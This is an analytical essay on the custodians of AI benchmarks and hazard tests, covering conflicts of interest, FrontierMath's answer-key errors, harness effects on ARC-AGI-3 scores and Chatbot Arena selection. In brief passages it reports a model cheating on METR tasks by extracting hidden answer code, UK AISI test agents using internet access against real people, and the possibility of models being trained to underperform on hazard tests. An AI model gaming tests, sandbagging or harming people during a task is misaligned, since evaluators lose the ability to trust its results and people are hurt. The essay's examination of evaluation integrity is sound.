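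CAISI weighted its five subject areas equally, which is a natural choice. Hacking and visual puzzles had one test each, however, while mathematics had three. As a result, the three tests on which DeepSeek did badly carried half of the total weight. If all nine tests had counted equally, those three would have carried a third, and the lag would probably have looked shorter.

CAISI took several sensible precautions. It fixed its set of benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones that made DeepSeek look worst. It ran the model's open weights on cloud machines it set up itself, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had configured the model properly. It also reported that DeepSeek's model was cheaper than a comparable American one on five of seven tests, an unwelcome result for an administration that had called DeepSeek more expensive the year before. But CAISI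 was too confident in calling the ARC-AGI-2 tasks "uncontaminated", because it acknowledges in the same report that third parties may have seen them.

British results provide a partial check on CAISI's finding. UK AISI found that on cyber tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro and another Chinese model matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. That lag is shorter than CAISI's eight months, though it covers only one subject. Both institutes found the Chinese models months behind, so CAISI didn't invent the gap to please its government.

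The two institutes tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, together in July 2026. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3's overall score was 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The institutes published the result only a month after CAISI had reportedly received the order to pause. They did not name the American models. Confidentiality agreements may explain this, but the public still learns how individual Chinese models perform and little about individual American ones.

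The result also shows that hazard scores can be ambiguous. A low score on a test of hacking ability means that a model is less dangerous, but newspapers reported Kimi K3's low score as a defeat for China.

### SecureBio's virology test

Nonprofits also hold important hazard tests. SecureBio, an American nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, built the Virology Capabilities Test with the Center for AI Safety. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) describes 322 questions about practical problems in virus laboratories, many with images. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts.

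SecureBio doesn't post the full test online, but it lets developers use its questions. OpenAI's safety reports describe running models on 350 virology questions from SecureBio, and Anthropic has used the Virology Capabilities Test in its own assessments. A developer that runs a test itself needs the answers as well as the questions. OpenAI described its set as "fully held-out", but outsiders have to rely on the company's statement, as they did with FrontierMath.

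These arrangements would make it easy for a developer to train its models to fail the test. But developers reported high scores in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic then introduced stricter safeguards because of biological risks. A company trying to hide its models' abilities would be unlikely to do this. The incentive to hide abilities will grow if governments begin to block releases because of such scores.

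SecureBio's main known funder is Coefficient Giving, so it shares Epoch AI's indirect tie to Anthropic. It has also helped build tests for developers. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI, helped write the virology paper. Like Gray Swan, SecureBio could benefit from alarming results. Its published comparison with human experts makes exaggeration somewhat harder, because other researchers can question whether the comparison was fair to the experts.

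A written test also can't show whether a model would help a beginner in a real laboratory. That requires an uplift study, which measures how much better people do with the model than without it. In November 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asked for public comments on a draft guide to such studies.

A hazard test can also cause harm while it runs. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had used their internet access to act against real people. AISI paused its most dangerous tests, and by October it could resume most of its work with tighter internet controls and live monitoring, according to its report *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI disclosed the incident itself, which is a reason to trust it as a keeper of such tests.

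### NIST's face-recognition tests

NIST kept private test sets long before it had an AI institute, and it still does. In its Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, which has run under various names since 2000, companies submit compiled software that works with NIST's interface. NIST runs the software on its own computers, using photographs that the companies never see, from sources such as visa applications, border crossings and police files. It limits how often each company can submit, so nobody can improve a score by sending in many slightly different versions. It publishes the error rates under the companies' names.

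NIST has published results that embarrassed the industry. In 2019 it reported on tests of 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers, using more than 18 million photographs of over 8 million people. Many falsely matched Asian and Black faces far more often than white ones, in some cases 10 to 100 times as often. NIST has also published results that were awkward for its own government. In 2018 it named the Chinese companies Yitu and SenseTime at or near the top of one of its main rankings.

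The arrangement works partly because the American agencies that supply many of the photographs also use face recognition, so they want to know which products make mistakes, whoever sells them. The arrangement's main weakness is that a company can submit a better version than the one it sells. Outsiders also can't look for mislabelled photographs, though with millions of images a few errors hardly affect the ranking.

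In July 2026 NIST began applying the same idea to general AI models. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) invites organizations to contribute private datasets and developers to contribute models. NIST tests the models in a sequestered environment in the order they arrive, and plans to publish each one's name, score and margin of uncertainty. The programme's first results cover one model on three tasks, which involve images from quantum science, genomics and public safety.

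This would be a good way to test open models, but it would be harder to use with the leading closed models. A face-recognition company risks little by sending NIST a compiled program, while OpenAI or Anthropic would be handing over weights worth billions of dollars. NIST's plan doesn't mention sealed hardware.

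## Errors, test conditions and publication decisions that outsiders cannot see

A few mislabelled photographs hardly affect NIST's face-recognition tests, which use millions, but errors matter more in a benchmark as small as FrontierMath, which had 350 problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 of them and removed another 12, or 42% of the benchmark in total. The scores had been wrong since 2024 because of mistakes in questions and answers that very few people could read, not because of a leak.

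A custodian also decides how a model runs during the test and which results the public sees. These decisions can change a score as much as a faulty answer key can.

### How the errors survived

Before the benchmark's launch, a second mathematician reviewed each problem without knowing who had written it. Epoch AI then had a sample reviewed again. According to systems-analysis.ru, that sample contained 35 problems, of which two had wrong answers, six lacked a necessary assumption and two were too easy to guess. Two wrong answers in 35 is close to the error rate of 1 in 20 that Epoch AI published, so Epoch AI probably didn't count most of the missing assumptions as errors. If all six are counted, and no problem had both faults, the rate was 8 in 35, or 23%. With such a small sample, the true rate could easily have been between 10% and 40%.

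Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* gives the original estimate of the error rate as 7%, including fatal ambiguities, and explains that Epoch AI collected errors as it found them. This works badly when models are weak. In 2024 models solved about 2% of the problems, so an answer that differed from the key was nearly always wrong. The key becomes suspect only when several strong models agree on a different answer.

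Anyone can check a public test for wrong answer keys without the owner's cooperation. Liang Yue and Eric Vance, two researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder, gave 12 models from three developers 5,406 questions from MMLU, a well-known multiple-choice test. They found 63 wrong answer keys among 69 disputed questions, as reported in EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). For most of FrontierMath, only Epoch AI and OpenAI had the answers needed for such a check.

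Epoch AI eventually reviewed the problems itself, and on 11 May 2026 it announced that the AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. It believed most of the flags were right and promised new scores after a thorough human review. The corrected version followed on 12 June. By then the share of problems found to have errors had grown to 42%, so the human reviewers either found errors that the AI had missed or also fixed less serious ones.

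| Part of the benchmark | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Problems after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

Epoch AI deserves credit for announcing the problem a month before it had a solution, and for keeping the old scores online. But outsiders still can't tell whether the 135 corrections are right, so they have to trust the new answer key, as they did the original.

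### What the correction did to the scores

Epoch AI reported that all the models' scores rose after the correction and their ranking stayed similar. It called the errors "small but critical", meaning that a small mistake in a problem could cause a correct solution to be marked wrong.

The old scores were therefore misleading about how much mathematics was beyond the models. In 2025 Epoch AI found that at least one model had solved 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, and estimated that existing models could reach at most 70% even with many attempts. We now know that only 162 to 172 of those 290 problems were free of errors, which is about as many as the models had solved. These may not be the same problems, since a model can sometimes get credit on a flawed one, but many of the problems that seemed too hard probably contained errors.

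The size of the rise is harder to explain for some models. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the consultancy Digital Applied, reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 35% on the old Tier 4 and 72.5% on the new one, and attributes most of the increase to the corrections. A rough calculation can test that explanation. About 29 of the 48 private problems in the old Tier 4 were sound. If a model got no credit on the flawed problems, and the repaired ones are about as hard as the rest, its new score should be close to its old success rate on those 29.

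| System | Solved on old Tier 4 | Share of the 29 sound problems | Score on new Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AI co-mathematician | 23 of 48 | 79% | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 17 of 48 | 59% | 72.5% |

The corrections can fully explain the rise in the score of Google's system, but they leave about 14 points of GPT-5.5's rise unexplained. Some of those points may be luck, because a score on 41 problems has a standard error of about 7 points. The old and new figures also come from different reports, which may have used different settings.

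The errors also make it harder to tell whether OpenAI gained from its access to the problems. GPT-5.4 Pro did worse on the 28 Tier 4 problems OpenAI had than on the 20 it had never seen, and one reason may be that fewer of the unseen problems had errors. If 15 of the 19 flawed problems were among the 28, GPT-5.4 Pro would have solved 7 of the 13 sound problems OpenAI had (54%) and 11 of the 16 sound problems it had not seen (69%), and the gap would shrink from 30 percentage points to 15. Epoch AI breaks the corrections down by tier, but not by whether OpenAI had access to the problem.

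### OpenAI and the data audit

Epoch AI lists OpenAI as a partner for a "FrontierMath Data Audit" in 2026. This is presumably the audit that led to the corrected version, but the list doesn't describe the work or give a price. OpenAI's role is not public. The company may only have paid for Epoch AI's time, or it may have supplied the AI model, pointed out possible errors or checked the corrections.

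Few organizations could have found the errors faster than OpenAI. It owns the original problems, has most of the solutions, and could run its models on the problems thousands of times to see where their answers consistently disagreed with the answer key. Refusing its help would have left the errors in the benchmark for longer.

But a developer has more reason to report some errors than others. Suppose 100 problems on a 300-problem test have wrong answer keys. Two equally good models each answer 60 of them correctly, including 40 that both get right. If the custodian corrects all 100 keys, both models gain 60 problems. If one developer reports only the keys that marked its own model's correct answers wrong, its model gains 60 problems and the rival gains 40. The developer's model is now almost 7 percentage points ahead, although every correction was right.

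This bias could arise without bad intent. A developer tends to look into the questions its model unexpectedly failed, and seldom those it passed. The choice of AI reviewer could have a similar effect, because a model is likely to flag an answer key that contradicts its own answer. Epoch AI's notices don't name the model it used for review. Its human review should have caught false alarms, but people can't easily catch errors the AI didn't flag without checking every problem from scratch.

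A smaller correction in January 2026 had already helped only OpenAI's models. Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems. In one, the grading program had rejected correct answers from five models, all OpenAI's. In the other, the question was wrong, so Epoch AI fixed it and reran every model that had scored above 10% on the tier. Only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it. Both had also gained from the first fix, so their scores rose by about four points in total.

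This doesn't look like favouritism. OpenAI's models were the strongest on Tier 4 at the time, and Epoch AI applied the 10% cutoff to every developer. The June correction is also some evidence against bias, since an Anthropic model ranked first after it. Still, outsiders can't check whether the audit was equally thorough in finding errors that had lowered the scores of other companies' models.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

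Even when a test's answer key has no errors, a model's score can depend heavily on the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's best score on the semi-private puzzle games as 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

The two harnesses differ in what the model retains. In the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra keeps only the notes it writes as it plays. The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations so that the model can build on earlier work.

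The foundation ran both harnesses at six settings for how much the model reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, standard harness | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
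| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The model did far better in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort than in the standard harness with maximum effort. It also used about half as many tokens on the games it solved in both. In the standard harness, it oddly did worse at low effort than at none. Its scores there seem to depend heavily on how well it takes notes.

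ARC Prize reports both scores because it thinks they measure different things. The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, which allows a fair comparison, and the foundation believes a truly general AI should be able to solve the games through that interface. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it, which is closer to how customers use the model.

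Both arguments are reasonable. People who play the games remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so a test that wipes the model's reasoning between moves is arguably unfair. But the adapter's results partly measure OpenAI's engineering, and a developer without similar features can't get the same benefit. The foundation also can't inspect the hidden reasoning that the adapter preserves.

Developers and journalists who want a good headline will usually prefer to quote the higher number. The foundation gives both at the top of its post, but its most striking claim, that the model used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels, relies on the adapter. It also concludes that GPT-6 Astra "clears this bar", though the model was far from solving the games in the standard harness. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has a listed score of 97.72% on the same benchmark. GPT-6 Astra's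 score is either 35 points lower or 2 points higher, depending on the harness, so a comparison means little unless both models' scores come from the same one.

The 12 runs cost about $360,000, and even the cheapest cost well over the $10,000 limit that the foundation sets for its own runs. The foundation doesn't say in its post who paid. If OpenAI provided the usage for free, the gift would be larger than any developer's donation on the foundation's published list, and readers should know about it.

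### When a test run fails

Custodians also have to decide what to do when a model's service stops responding. Epoch AI has handled this differently for different companies:

| Model | What went wrong | What Epoch AI did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro | Requests timed out in the usual harness | Ran Tier 4 by hand on the ChatGPT website |
| Google's Gemini 3 Pro | Errors on 10 of 290 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 3 of 48 in Tier 4 | Retried at least ten times, then marked the problems wrong |
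| xAI's Grok 4 | Errors on 8 of 48 problems in Tier 4 | Sent the problems straight to scoring, which usually marked them wrong |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Frequent errors at the company hosting the model | Tested a random 100 problems from Tiers 1–3 and retried until all had finished |

OpenAI's model got the most generous treatment. Epoch AI explained that a manual run on the website seemed worthwhile while it worked on the timeouts, and GPT-5.2 Pro scored a record 31%. But OpenAI chooses the website's tools and settings, so the model didn't take the test under the usual conditions. Google's model scored 19%, and solving all three problems that failed would have raised its score to only 25%, still below the record. The uncertainty is larger for Grok 4, which solved one problem out of 48. Its score could in theory have been anywhere from 2% to 19%, though nobody would expect it to solve all eight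 problems that failed.

In November 2025, Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens because more and more of them were running out. It then reran only a selection of recent, strong models, so older models kept scores from the tighter limit. Each decision makes sense on its own, and we know about them only because Epoch AI published them. A reader who saw only the ranking would not have known that the models had been tested under somewhat different conditions.

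### Publishing the best of many versions

LMArena runs Chatbot Arena, which rates models by visitors' votes and so doesn't need an answer key. It started as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and became a company in 2025. The public supplies the prompts, but LMArena has let developers test unreleased models privately and decide afterwards which one to release.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argued that this gave a few large companies an unfair advantage. They identified 27 private versions that Meta had tested before Llama 4's release. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had received 19.2% and 20.4% of all the data from the site's contests, while 83 open-weight models had together received 29.7%. This matters because developers can train on the data. In one experiment, adding data from the site to a model's training raised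 its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the site, so they had a conflict of interest too.

LMArena replied that the paper contained factual errors and misleading statements. It said that its policy on testing unreleased models had long been public, that any developer could submit more models, and that it published ratings only for models the public could use. It also rejected a simulation in the paper that showed large gains from choosing the best of many versions. It argued that a developer that tries several models and releases the one people like best is simply releasing a better model.

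Whether LMArena is right depends on how much the versions really differ. Suppose first that they don't differ at all. Each version's measured rating is then its true rating plus some luck from the votes. If the luck follows a bell curve with standard error σ, the expected rating of the best of n versions is

true rating + c(n) × σ,

where c(n) is the average maximum of n random draws from a standard bell curve. For two versions it is 1/√π, or about 0.56, and it grows slowly after that.

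The size of σ depends on the number of votes. Between evenly matched models, one percentage point in the share of votes corresponds to about 7 rating points. After 3,000 votes, the standard error of that share is 0.5/√3000, or 0.9 percentage points, so σ is about 6.3 rating points.

| Versions tested | c(n) | Expected overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 7 points |
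| 10 | 1.54 | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 13 points |

A developer that tested 27 identical models could thus expect to announce a rating 13 points too high. With only 1,000 votes for each version, the error would be about 22 points. An error of this size is enough to overtake several rivals when the top models are close together. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, and the ratings differed by 17 points.

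In reality the versions differ in quality, which helps LMArena's case. Suppose their true ratings vary with a standard deviation of 15 points. The measured ratings then have a standard deviation of √(15² + 6.3²), or about 16.3, and the best of 27 should be about 33 points above the average version. About 85% of that lead, or 28 points, reflects real differences in quality. The other 5 points are luck and should disappear if LMArena rates the released model on fresh votes.

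LMArena is therefore right that luck alone needn't distort its rankings much, as long as it collects new votes after release. But a real lead on the site isn't necessarily a lead in general ability. A developer that tests 27 versions learns much more than a rival that tests one about what visitors like, which may be a chatty tone or a longer answer.

In April 2025 Meta advertised an LMArena rating of 1,417, which was second place, for an "experimental" version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation and did not release. When LMArena added the version that people could download, it ranked 32nd. LMArena said that Meta's interpretation of its policy did not match what it expected from developers, and changed the policy.

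Similar selection affects news about AI solving famous mathematics problems. A company that tries hundreds of open problems can announce the few its model solves and stay silent about the rest. Adamczewski and Bloom avoid this in *FrontierMath Erdős* by fixing the list of problems beforehand. Bloom chose 68 of 652 problems for their interest and difficulty, and every model had a budget of $300 per problem. The best model solved two problems. Reporting this as a score of 3% is less exciting than announcing two solutions, but it takes into account the 66 problems the model failed to solve.

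### Early access and the timing of results

Evaluators often test a model before the public can use it. Epoch AI, for example, had early access to GPT-5.4 and disclosed this when it published the score. Early access usually comes with an embargo, an agreement not to publish before a certain time. Embargoes have legitimate uses, such as keeping a launch secret and giving evaluators time to finish their work instead of racing to be first.

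A lack of time can affect scores. Epoch AI ran into Gemini's errors while trying to publish results soon after the models came out, and it cited the "highly time-sensitive nature" of the work to explain how it scored Grok 4. Gemini 2.5 Pro had errors on 21 problems in the first test but none when Epoch AI later reran it. A developer that gives an evaluator a week's head start is therefore less likely to lose points to a technical fault.

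A developer can also use early access to choose which results to publicize. If it lets five evaluators test a model and quotes only the most flattering score in its announcement, it benefits from the same kind of selection as a company that tests five versions and reports only the best. An embargo makes this easier if the other four evaluators can't publish until after the launch. If a result is bad enough, the developer can change the model before releasing it. That is good when the fault is dangerous, but the public may never learn that the fault existed. To judge an early result, readers need to know whether and when the evaluator was free to publish a bad one.

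Delays in publishing results matter even without an embargo, because people remember the first number they hear. For 17 weeks, the only public score for o3 on FrontierMath was OpenAI's, at about 25%. Epoch AI did not publish its much lower result until April 2025, TechRepublic reported.

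## Rules and outside checks that make a custodian trustworthy

Custodians can rarely cut every tie to a developer, but they can adopt rules that make those ties harder to act on. A publication deadline limits a custodian's discretion, and refusing developers' money removes the fear of losing it. No single rule covers early access, dependence on money, outside commercial ties and discretion together, so a custodian needs several.

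### Terms to settle before anyone writes a question

Custodians should tell contributors before they sign who is paying for a test and who will have access to it. A mathematician who learns that a developer is paying and will get the solutions can then refuse to write problems, rather than only being able to complain after handing them in. Since the FrontierMath dispute, Epoch AI has promised to tell every contributor who is paying. On its funding page, it also commits to disclosing "any research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry". It doesn't say there how soon it will disclose them, although timing was a large part of the problem with FrontierMath.

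Disclosure leaves the conflict of interest in place and relies on readers to allow for it, which people do badly. In an experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had a better view but earned more when the guesses were high. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive exaggerated more. The guessers didn't discount their advice enough, and guessed less accurately than those who weren't told of the incentive.

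If the custodian owns the questions, a sponsor can't decide which of its rivals may see them, and the custodian can correct, retire or publish them without the sponsor's permission. Epoch AI kept ownership of FrontierMath: Open Problems partly for this reason. But owning the questions protects them only while the custodian's own owners stay the same. Scale AI still owned its private test sets after Meta, an AI developer, bought part of the company.

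Equal access removes one developer's advantage over the others, but it doesn't prevent inflated scores. If Epoch AI had also given the FrontierMath solutions to Google and Anthropic, OpenAI would have lost its advantage, but all three companies could have trained on the answers. A simpler and safer rule for questions with fixed answers is to show them to no developer before the test. ARC Prize follows this rule, though its semi-private tasks reach developers' servers during testing.

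A ban on training should be in writing and name the other uses that can raise a score, such as writing similar problems or comparing versions of a model. Custodians can do little to monitor compliance, but they can enforce the ban in court if a breach is discovered. A developer's own staff can also cite the ban when a colleague wants to use the questions.

### Rules for staff, money and deadlines

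Recusal keeps people with personal ties to a developer out of decisions that affect it. ARC Prize requires board members and staff to disclose shares, advisory roles, and past or pending jobs at any lab it tests. Anyone with such a tie takes no part in decisions about testing that lab or publishing its results. This rule is stricter than the AEF-1 checklist's question about current employment, which did not cover an evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic.

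The rule applies to labs that the foundation tests, so it doesn't obviously cover the founders' stake in Ndea, which competes with those labs. If it did, Chollet and Knoop would have to stay out of nearly every decision about testing, which in March 2026 would have left only one of the three board members to make them. The rule doesn't cover the design of new benchmarks, where a tie to Ndea could matter most.

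METR has avoided financial dependence on developers by refusing money from them and their employees. A custodian that can't afford to do this could cap each developer's share of its budget. Google's $100,000 gift made up 14% of the donations with listed amounts on ARC Prize's donation page in March 2026. A 5% cap would have reduced it to about $32,000 without affecting the smaller gifts from Nous Research and Prime Intellect. The cap would have to count free credits at their list price. Even then, 15 developers giving 5% each would provide three-quarters of the budget, and all of them might prefer a lenient test.

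Fixed deadlines limit a custodian's choice of when to publish. ARC Prize promises not to "withhold, edit, or delay" results for a sponsor, and its 30-day deadline for a model already on the market starts when testing ends. But the foundation decides whether to begin a test, so the deadline did not require a score for Claude Fable 5 while the foundation was refusing Anthropic's terms.

Custodians could also keep a public register of the tests they have started. Medical researchers have to register many drug trials, which makes it easier to notice when results never appear. A custodian could list an unreleased model under a codename and identify it after release. METR already gives each non-public model a codename for its internal discussions. A register would have shown how many Llama 4 versions Meta tried on Chatbot Arena, and whether a fifth company dropped out of METR's risk assessment.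 But developers might agree to fewer voluntary tests if they could no longer withdraw quietly.

### Outside review and penalties

ARC Prize has an academic panel that reviews its scoring, data security and publication standards. The members are Todd Gureckis of New York University, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute and Vishal Misra of Columbia University. The panel also advises on which outside results to verify and on suspected cheating, but it "does not review every individual test result". It could notice if a rule, such as the 3-point limit for ARC-AGI-2, were badly designed, but it might not notice if ARC Prize applied a good rule unfairly. ARC Prize doesn't say in its policy who appoints the panel or whether its members may publish a disagreement.

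The foundation lets outsiders check some of its work without the panel. It publishes its testing code, the models' answers to the public ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 tasks, and replays of individual ARC-AGI-3 games. Anyone can rerun a public task and compare the result, which is a good check on the procedure but not on the semi-private scores that make the news.

ARC Prize can also punish anyone who manipulates its results. It may remove their scores, announce the removal, and bar them from future testing, permanently if necessary. A permanent ban on Google or OpenAI would also hurt the foundation, which would lose much of the interest in its leaderboard and, in Google's case, a donor. These penalties apply only to those being tested, and nobody outside the foundation could penalize it for missing its own deadline or ignoring its recusal rule.

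Wohnig and colleagues propose a testing network, PeerBench, that would also penalize the people who run the tests. Its "validators" would write and review the questions, and those who broke the rules would lose reputation or a deposit. To deter someone who cares only about money, the deposit has to exceed the gain from cheating divided by the chance of getting caught. If cheating is worth $1 million and the network catches one cheat in ten, the deposit must be more than $10 million. Few nonprofits or academics could put up that much, so most of the deterrence would have to come from reputation.

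### How three custodians' policies compare

METR's public commitments on conflicts of interest are shorter than ARC Prize's. METR aims to reduce conflicts "where possible" and to disclose "any unmitigated conflicts" in its reports on companies. Its policy against taking developers' money is much stricter than any that ARC Prize or Epoch AI has adopted, but its agreements with developers have sometimes given those companies control over what it publishes.

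When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report. METR (2026) said both sides informally understood the review to be about confidential information, and that METR had not changed any conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". Like OpenAI's verbal promise about FrontierMath, the informal understanding would have given METR little protection if the two sides had disagreed.

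METR rarely tests closed models without such agreements. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports. Only the three on DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights are public, had no company involvement.

Epoch AI asks six questions about a possible partner, one of which is about "full editorial independence over publishable outputs," so a project could presumably go ahead with only partial independence.

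| | ARC Prize | METR | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff with ties to a developer | Must disclose them and step aside | Reduces conflicts "where possible" and discloses the rest | No rule on its funding page |
| Developers' money | Accepts and discloses it | Refuses money but accepts free model use | Accepts fees and discloses sponsorship |
| Control over publication | Sponsors have none | Depends on the agreement | Seeks full editorial independence |
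| Publication deadline | 30 days | Depends on the agreement | None on its funding page |
| Main weakness | Nobody outside can enforce the rules | Developers can restrict the use of non-public information | Few of the commitments are firm rules |

### Ways to rely less on the custodian's word

Truong and colleagues propose keeping test questions private but making the test's design public, following the model of the SAT. The College Board keeps SAT questions secret, but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades for different groups of students. Truong and colleagues judge that Scale AI discloses much less about the design of its SEAL leaderboards, publishing only the broad task categories. The approach also suits hazard tests, and UK AISI describes a similar Canadian proposal under which evaluators would explain their aims and methods but withhold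 dangerous questions.

Truong and colleagues would also keep some of the scoring secret. They cite economic models in which an agent that doesn't know how much each measure counts spreads its effort more widely. A developer that knew programming made up 80% of a score would concentrate on programming, but one that had to guess might improve the model more evenly. However, a custodian could change a secret scoring formula to suit a developer it favours. Readers could not have seen that CAISI's weighting made DeepSeek's lag look longer if CAISI had not published the weights.

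METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a scoring rule can change a result. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Under METR's standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, the time horizon was about 11 hours. Counting the cheating attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours, and leaving them out gave 71 hours. METR had a rule in place beforehand, published all three figures and called none of them robust. A custodian that published only one figure could have made the model look much more or less capable.

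To commit itself without revealing its questions or scoring formula, a custodian can publish a cryptographic fingerprint, also called a hash. A program such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters, and changing a single comma gives a completely different string. The custodian would proceed as follows:

1. It adds a long random string to each question and answer, and keeps the string secret.
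2. It publishes the fingerprint of each resulting file before the test.
3. When it retires a question, it releases the file, and anyone can recompute the fingerprint and compare.

Without the random string, someone who knew a question's exact wording and that its answer was a whole number below a million could find the answer by testing each possibility against the fingerprint. A dishonest custodian who wanted to swap a question for a prepared alternative with the same fingerprint would need around 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than any computer could make.

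Fingerprints would have settled two of the questions about FrontierMath. If Epoch AI had published them for a held-out subset in December 2024, outsiders could later have confirmed that the subset already existed when OpenAI announced o3's score. In June 2026, comparing old and new fingerprints would have shown which entries had changed. Labelling each entry as shared or held-out would also have shown how many corrections fell in each group. Publishing fingerprints takes almost no time or money, but they can't show who has read a problem or whether its answer is right.

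Outsiders can check answers only if the custodian releases some of the questions. In PeerBench, validators would publish fingerprints of the questions in advance and later reveal a random selection for others to check. The custodian shouldn't choose the sample itself, because it could pick its best questions. It could instead base the selection on a public lottery drawn after it publishes the fingerprints.

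Checking a random sample of 20 problems could have cast serious doubt on FrontierMath's published error rate of 1 in 20. Since 42% of the problems were faulty, the sample would have included at least four faulty ones about 99% of the time. If the published rate had been correct, that would have happened less than 2% of the time. Experts would still have needed to do a good deal of work to find the faults.

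Replacing the released questions might not cost much. At the outside estimate of $400,000 to $2 million for 1,000 problems, 20 new ones would have cost between $8,000 and $40,000. Problems hard enough for today's models probably cost more, but a custodian with millions of dollars in grants could afford to replace a few each year. Cost is a better objection to PeerBench as a whole, which needs secret questions, a sealed testing system and many reviewers. Wohnig and colleagues acknowledge that it demands "greater up-front effort". It would also be slow, because a new model couldn't get a fully comparable score until an official testing round, and by then its developer might have released a successor.

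Several custodians can test the same model on different private sets, so that no single custodian decides the model's reputation. UK AISI and CAISI provided such a check on DeepSeek V4 Pro. If one custodian reported a far better result than the others, readers would have reason to ask why. But custodians measure different skills, so their results can look biased when they aren't. Sharing one secret test among them would make the results easier to compare, but more people and computers could then leak it.

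Custodians aren't fully independent of one another either. Epoch AI says it has worked with METR, the EU AI Office and the British science ministry, which includes UK AISI. It helped METR build a software engineering benchmark in 2025. Evaluators that share clients, or donors such as Schmidt Sciences, may hesitate to criticize each other, and a mistake they share could go undetected in several tests that seem separate.

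Pooled funding would make custodians less dependent on individual developers, so a custodian could publish a harsh result without losing a client. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes an AI Assessment Fund that all the leading companies would pay into. The Frontier Model Forum would organize the first contributions from its founding members. But the Forum belongs to the developers, so it would be a poor choice to decide who receives the grants. An unhappy company could also stop paying into a voluntary fund, which a compulsory levy would prevent. American law already requires listed companies to fund the body that sets their accounting standards.

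A single fund would also concentrate power. If most custodians depended on it, its managers could end an unpopular line of testing by rejecting one application. PeerBench has a similar weakness, because Wohnig and colleagues want one system to govern all benchmarks. Many validators would share control, but developers employ a large share of the people qualified to be validators. A mixture of funds and custodians would be less tidy but harder for anyone to control.

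### What laws and agreements require

The EU has the clearest legal rule on independence. Under the AI Act, the Commission can appoint outside experts to test general-purpose models on its behalf, and those experts must be independent of any provider of AI systems or models. Members of the Commission's scientific panel must also publish a declaration of interests. Scale AI would find it very hard to meet the independence requirement because of Meta's stake in the company. Epoch AI's paid work for developers would at least raise questions about its independence.

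Rules on access to models may also help custodians. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, welcomed a draft EU regulation that would let evaluators examine a model's weights and hosting infrastructure, and give them the same access as the developer's staff. An evaluator with the weights could run private test questions without sending them to the developer.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories agree to have independent outside evaluators test their most capable models for the most serious risks. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already known to be safe enough, or if they searched early, for example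 through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found nobody suitable.

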